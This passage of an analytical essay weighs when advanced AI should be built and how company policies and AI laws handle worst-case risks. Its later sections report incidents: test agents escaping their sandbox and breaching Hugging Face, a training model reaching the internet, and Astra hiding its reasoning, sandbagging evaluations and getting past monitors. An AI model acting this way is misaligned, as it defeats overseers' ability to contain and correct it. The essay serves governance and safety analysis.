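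Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is p₀ today and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Expected years of life are highest if people launch after a delay of

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or at once if this is negative. The delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

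| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Waiting to launch advanced AI is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of extinction by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The formula implies that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, they would launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 19 per cent.

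That result depends heavily on the model's constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, a year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year. The constant rate puts too many deaths in the near future because much of the world's population is young. With a rate of 0.8 per cent, the formula's stopping point falls to about 6 per cent, and a starting risk of 20 per cent would justify waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months.

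Bostrom also considers many complications that affect when to launch. If people care less about years further in the future, they should usually wait longer. If the risk is 50 per cent and safety doesn't improve, a yearly discount of 3 per cent changes the answer from launching now to never launching. People may also value extra centuries less than the decades they already expect. Bostrom notes that few would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them priority would usually favour an earlier launch.

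He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished AGI, before anyone deploys it widely. In his models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) described a similar trade-off earlier. It found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even higher risks.

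Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, what people actually want, and their consent. He thinks most people would not accept a 95 per cent, or even a 1 per cent, chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets future generations aside and doesn't by itself support any policy. A reply in the paper's forum discussion, apparently by Bostrom, describes the focus on existing people as one possible part of a more plausible view.

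Averages also don't show how a risk is distributed among people. In the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies has the same value as the certain death of 97 per cent of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Many people who would consider the gamble would find the certain deaths monstrous. However, Häggström's objections don't re-establish the premise that no benefit could compensate for the loss. Bostrom's strongest point is that existing people face death whether or not advanced AI is built, so the benefit may be of the same kind as the loss.

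How much the missing probability matters depends on whose limit one accepts. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates, from 0.25 to 12 per cent, lies above Price's limit and below both of Bostrom's simple cut-offs. Only Aaronson's limit, 2 per cent, falls within that range. Someone who accepts Price's limit or either of Bostrom's could therefore reach a decision without knowing which of those experts was right. Most of the disagreement between Price and Bostrom is about how to value what AI might bring.

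### What happens if a developer refrains

Waiting is safe for the taxi passengers but not for Bostrom's patient. The fourth premise concerns this difference. Whether that premise holds for advanced AI depends on the alternative to building it, which could be that nobody ever builds it, that others build it, or that everyone builds it later.

Suppose a careful developer can build advanced AI now. In the table, extinction counts as −1,000 and life going on much as it does today counts as 0. The four columns are different ways the problem of controlling AI might turn out.

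| | Control is easy | Control takes care | Control takes more time | Control never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer builds now | +100 | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Nobody ever builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless rival builds now | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Everyone waits, then builds regardless | +90 | +90 | +90 | −1,000 |
| Everyone waits until control works | +90 | +90 | +90 | 0 |

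With a fixed floor of −100, the three standards give these verdicts on building now:

| What happens if the developer refrains | Fixed floor | Worst against worst | State by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds | Only refraining passes | Building fails | Building fails |
| Careless rival builds now | Neither passes | Building passes | Building passes |
| Everyone waits, then builds regardless | Neither passes | Building passes | Building fails |
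| Everyone waits until control works | Only refraining passes | Building fails | Building fails |

The worst outcome of building is −1,000 in every case, so building never meets the floor. The comparative verdicts change because refraining has a different outcome in each case. If a careless rival would build anyway, a careful developer who builds makes nothing worse in any column and prevents a disaster in one. If everyone would otherwise wait and then build regardless, both choices have the same worst outcome, but building now gives up the chance that more time would have been enough.

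Bostrom would dispute the zeros assigned to refraining, because a world without superintelligence remains exposed to other threats. If an engineered pandemic would kill everyone unless a superintelligence stopped it, refraining could also lead to −1,000. Neither choice would then meet the floor, and comparing their worst cases would permit building. Before counting this outcome, people should ask for as much evidence as they did for losing control of AI, including evidence that a superintelligence could stop the pandemic.

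### Who else would build it

Developers often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take over, and there is some support for this. Bostrom estimated in 2026 that the leading developer was at most a few months ahead. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think that other states could match the most advanced systems within months. A company that stopped alone would probably gain the world little time.

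But the careful developer may help create the careless rival. Häggström recounts how DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could say that competing was safer than leaving the field to the others, and each intensified the competition. If a rival would have taken its time without that pressure, refraining would bring +90 in the column where control takes more time, so building would fail the state-by-state standard.

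The verdict also depends on who is choosing. If five companies each assume that the other four will build carelessly anyway, the state-by-state standard permits all five to go ahead. If they decided together, they would compare building now with everyone waiting, and the same standard would forbid building now. Häggström says the excuse that others will build anyway explains the companies' behaviour but does not justify it. He likens companies that rely on it to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

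Waiting may not mean losing the race. RAND researchers suggest that firms or countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could overtake early movers that suffer serious disruption. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty about AI makes seeking dominance risky and gives rivals a reason to cooperate. These arguments weaken the incentive to hurry, though they don't guarantee that anyone will slow down.

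Governments could try to change what happens if a developer refrains from building advanced AI. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions, which requires no new authority but ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, but work may move to less cooperative countries or, if the moratorium exempts national security, to the military. An international ban would cover the most developers, but he fears it might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. He also warns that computing hardware could keep improving during a pause, making later progress more sudden and more dangerous.

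Druzin and colleagues propose a legal basis for joint action. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against possible human extinction. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still disputed. If courts accepted the argument, the obligation would also apply to rival states, which is its main advantage over voluntary restraint. But it would not specify what regulation a state must adopt, and a duty to regulate AI is weaker than a duty not to build it.

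### Measures that would help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible. They mainly propose building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their computer systems, pay researchers who report security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also protect people against attacks that don't involve AI.

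Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would have to become steadily stricter. A government might begin by testing models before release and end by licensing developers and restricting models that anyone can download. They recall that the American government once tried to limit the spread of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies.

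Resilience does well in many states of the world and gives up little compared with a ban. But the detailed examples of it are mostly about people misusing AI to attack computers or make biological weapons. Screening DNA orders might block one way an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill people, but not the others. In the column where control never works, the payoff might still be −1,000 even in a more resilient world. Resilience is therefore a good reason to reject the choice between a ban and doing nothing, but we would still have to decide whether to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

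### Who has to prove what

Public appeals have assigned the burden of proof in different ways. An open letter of March 2023, signed by many leading AI scientists, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said developers should build powerful AI only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. No pause followed. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't specify what a developer would have to show before going ahead, which may be one reason people building the technology could sign it.

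The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was more demanding. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. This corresponds to the last row of the table, in which everyone waits until control works. That row meets the fixed floor without permanently giving up the benefits of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had gone further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the month before, by proposing a global ban that also covered advanced computing infrastructure and research into better AI algorithms.

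The condition about public support resembles Häggström's demand for consent. He asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree, rather than giving every person a veto, but nobody has a way to hold such a vote.

Kapoor and Narayanan think a government must justify restricting an activity, and that it needs a stronger justification when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm, when the restrictions fall on people who wouldn't directly cause the harm, and when it bypasses the normal democratic process. This is sensible for harms that people can observe and then correct, but less convincing for extinction, which nobody could correct after it happened.

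Developers would find it hard to meet the opposite burden of showing that a very capable system is safe. Häggström gives three reasons why testing can't show this. No finite set of tests can cover every situation the system will meet. A system that understands it is being tested may hide what it can do. And people have to run the system to test it, which may already be dangerous. The tests in Bostrom's model have a related weakness, because a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass five in a row about a third of the time.

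If no evidence could ever be good enough, putting the burden of proof on developers would amount to a permanent ban, and the benefits of waiting until control works would never arrive. Scientists might also keep disagreeing, as the forecasters did, even after the evidence improved. Whoever imposes a ban could reduce the risk of it becoming permanent by stating in advance what would end it. Bostrom thinks rules that allow AGI only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough.

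## Worst-case tests in AI companies' policies and in AI law

Developers already work under written safety criteria for less capable systems. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, other companies have similar policies, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since added their own requirements. Each of these texts can be read as a decision rule that leaves some outcomes out, has the developer examine bad cases among the rest, and sets some standard for going ahead, though none is a pure worst-case test.

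### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version, from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its definitions in September 2026. It covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
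- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach the level just described.
- Net new: people could not do the same thing, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

Three areas of capability currently meet all five: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

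The plausibility condition is close to the filter of scientific plausibility. Measurability differs, because the lack of a good test for a danger is no evidence that the danger is remote. OpenAI places some capabilities that fail the conditions in a second group, which it studies without setting thresholds. In the 2025 version, this group includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its own safeguards. These abilities are central to the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI. OpenAI left self-copying and long-range autonomy untracked because its accounts of how they would lead to harm were not yet mature enough.

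In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named dangers that meet all five of its conditions. Even conditions that seem mild can together exclude many dangers. If each condition admitted 80 per cent of the real dangers, independently of the others, only about a third would meet all five. The framework still covers some of what the conditions exclude. Once a model is dangerous enough in a tracked area, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and those safeguards must withstand any ability to undermine them that testers have found.

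OpenAI sets two capability levels for the dangers it tracks. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, using the best settings and tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound because attackers may find better methods later.

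OpenAI uses worst-case reasoning to judge what a model can do, but its standard for going ahead is less strict. It may release a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, taking into account how likely the harm is. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

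OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that without a stated level of assurance the document isn't much of a commitment. An internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. In terms of the worst-case test, the people who want to release the model also choose k, and they can choose it after seeing the results.

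### Capabilities that nobody can rule out

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5's reasoning model.

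Anthropic had done something similar that May. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more capable models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied Level 3, which is aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed Level 3, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out the need. It did rule out the need for Level 4.

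Before making these decisions, the companies already had reasons to treat the danger as more than a mere possibility. They had an account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and test results suggesting that their models were getting close to being able to do so. They were unsure only whether a particular model had reached that point, and they assumed it had unless they could show otherwise.

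The precaution's fairly low cost also mattered. Suppose extra safeguards cost $1 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $1 billion in damage. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1 per cent. If the precaution were instead a halt to development costing $100 million, the chance would have to exceed 10 per cent. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a capability will therefore find the rule easy to follow at the High level and much harder at the Critical level, where the prescribed response is to halt development.

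Anthropic had gone further and promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 of its policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and the company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This replaces a fixed minimum standard with one that depends on what competitors would do. When several companies are closely matched, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under such a policy.

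OpenAI has a narrower exception of this kind. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but the safeguards of the least careful company still determine how far OpenAI may relax its own.

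### An open-weight model at its most dangerous

Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't tighten the safeguards after release, as it could with a model that runs on its own computers. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), describes how they trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

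They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the High level in both areas, and with open-weight models from other developers. The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models but did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

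The comparison with o3 supports a fixed standard, because o3 is below High and a weaker model should be too. However, it covers only what one team could achieve with the methods of 2025, and nobody can recall the weights if someone later does better. The comparison with other open-weight models helps judge what one release adds, but it can allow capability to rise gradually over many releases. Twenty releases that each raised capability by 5 per cent would multiply it by about 2.7, though none would be a substantial advance on the last. Measuring against a fixed year avoids this problem. OpenAI does so in biology, where it defines High capability against the tools of 2021.

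### Foreseeable harm in AI law

Lawmakers have mostly counted only foreseeable outcomes. The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term that includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers who follow it must look for other risks in addition to four that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

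Under the code, a developer may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. This is the closest any of the three jurisdictions comes to a worst-case test, but the developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information that people could already get elsewhere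 in a similar form, which resembles OpenAI's "net new" condition.

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Courts could ask what a competent developer would have known, as they do in negligence cases. Or they could look mainly at what the developer had written down, in which case a company that listed fewer dangers would have fewer duties. The law doesn't set a limit on risk either. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so California mainly enforces commitments that the companies write themselves.

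New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed this ban and replaced most of the act with requirements modelled on California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

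In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document to meet the European and Californian requirements. It adopts Europe's four categories and California's wording about foreseeable and material risks. It also states as a practice the approach OpenAI took earlier with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which was to treat models as having crossed a threshold when the company was "unable to rule out" that they had.

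| | What it leaves out | Bad case to examine | What permits action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangers that fail any of five conditions | A model without refusals, used by a skilled attacker, or one that misbehaves | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| EU AI Act and code | Effects that are neither actual nor reasonably foreseeable | Four specified risks and any others the developer finds | Risks the developer determines to be acceptable |
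| California's SB 53 | Unforeseeable or immaterial risks, and smaller harms | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Publishing a framework and following it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the High level for cyberattacks, and on an unreleased model that it has since deactivated.

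OpenAI's published documents had already covered this kind of outcome. The Preparedness Framework warned in 2025 that a model able to get past sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted software, could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The May 2026 document counted evading a developer's controls as loss of control. The escape was therefore plausible and feasibly foreseeable.

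But few duties followed from the warning. The framework linked the danger to a model's ability to act alone for long periods, which OpenAI was studying but not tracking. It required safeguards against misbehaving models at the High level for large-scale internal use, but did not list them for a single test. OpenAI's levels for loss of control were mostly "exploratory". The severity conditions were also too high to cover the breach, since nobody has suggested that it caused anything like thousands of casualties, or even the 50 in California's law.

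The gap was widest in monitoring. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that monitoring had concentrated on internal use of the most advanced models and on the main training runs, and did not cover every training run or other use in which models had tools. The company tested its safeguards against the same situation and concluded that those it applied to released products, which were stronger than the ones on its internal tests, would have prevented the incident.

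Worst-case testing can itself be risky. To learn the most harm a model could do, testers remove its refusals, give it good tools and set it difficult targets, which may be the riskiest way anyone ever uses it. A rule about which outcomes count therefore has to cover testing as well as release. If a company lists escape as a danger of releasing a model but not of evaluating it, the rule misses a worst case that can happen during the evaluation.

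Californian developers also have to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. An evaluation of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make a model deceive anyone, so the exclusion would not clearly cover a case like this. But the behaviour must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it is open to dispute whether a breach that does limited damage shows that.

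OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in research until it had restored a safer route. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release. Monitors now check all such training and every evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to single events.

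In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a process for disclosing unexpected behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. Smaller incidents can be evidence about a catastrophe, so publishing them helps with the severity problem.

### The first model at the Critical level

While OpenAI was making these changes, it tested Astra, a more capable model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. If a model reaches that level, the framework's wording requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements.

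Whether this followed the rule depends on two questions that OpenAI decides: whether failing to rule out the Critical level counts as reaching it, and whether the new requirements were the missing standard. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still planning the revision.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. The company had considered two ways Astra could do severe harm: a malicious person might use it, or it might take unauthorised action by itself.

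Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with malicious use, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, someone who made ten would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers and account monitoring provide further protection, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

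To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July incident with decoy targets. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra's true rate is zero. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors still flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour, about half as often as Sol.

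OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past the internal monitors. OpenAI pointed out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. But good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding its intentions. A strict worst-case test that counted successful evasion as a possible outcome might have forbidden the release, whereas the "sufficiently minimize" standard allowed OpenAI to weigh the finding against the improvements.

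### Safety cases for training

On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company had already spent two months building defences against this outcome, so its mistake was overestimating its safeguards, not leaving the outcome out of consideration.

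Eight days later, OpenAI proposed a stricter requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using them in decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems.

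Under the Preparedness Framework, the strictest duties begin when tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, or when OpenAI can't rule that out. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to argue for safety before it continues, even if nothing has gone wrong. But the argument covers only the dangers the developer thought of, so it can fail by leaving something out, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

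The guidelines are more specific about who may dismiss a danger. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that they call for several senior people, including a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and for any of them to be able to veto the run. If three reviewers each missed a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because they work for the same company and face the same competitors. An outside reviewer with a veto would protect better against the kind of decision that TEPCO's managers made.

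Training runs should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises other recommendations, including keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

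By November OpenAI had extended the approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try repeatedly to break out of the containment. It had also held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

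The company has since proposed that its competitors accept similar conditions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed level of capability. Developers would first have to prove that people can monitor the models well enough. Altman and Brockman also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, though these limits could rise as safety methods improve. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company thinks it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future.

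Taken literally, that is a fixed floor, which would forbid superintelligence as long as loss of control remained a real possibility. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels and what part governments would play. To measure capability, it favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores for its own models come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
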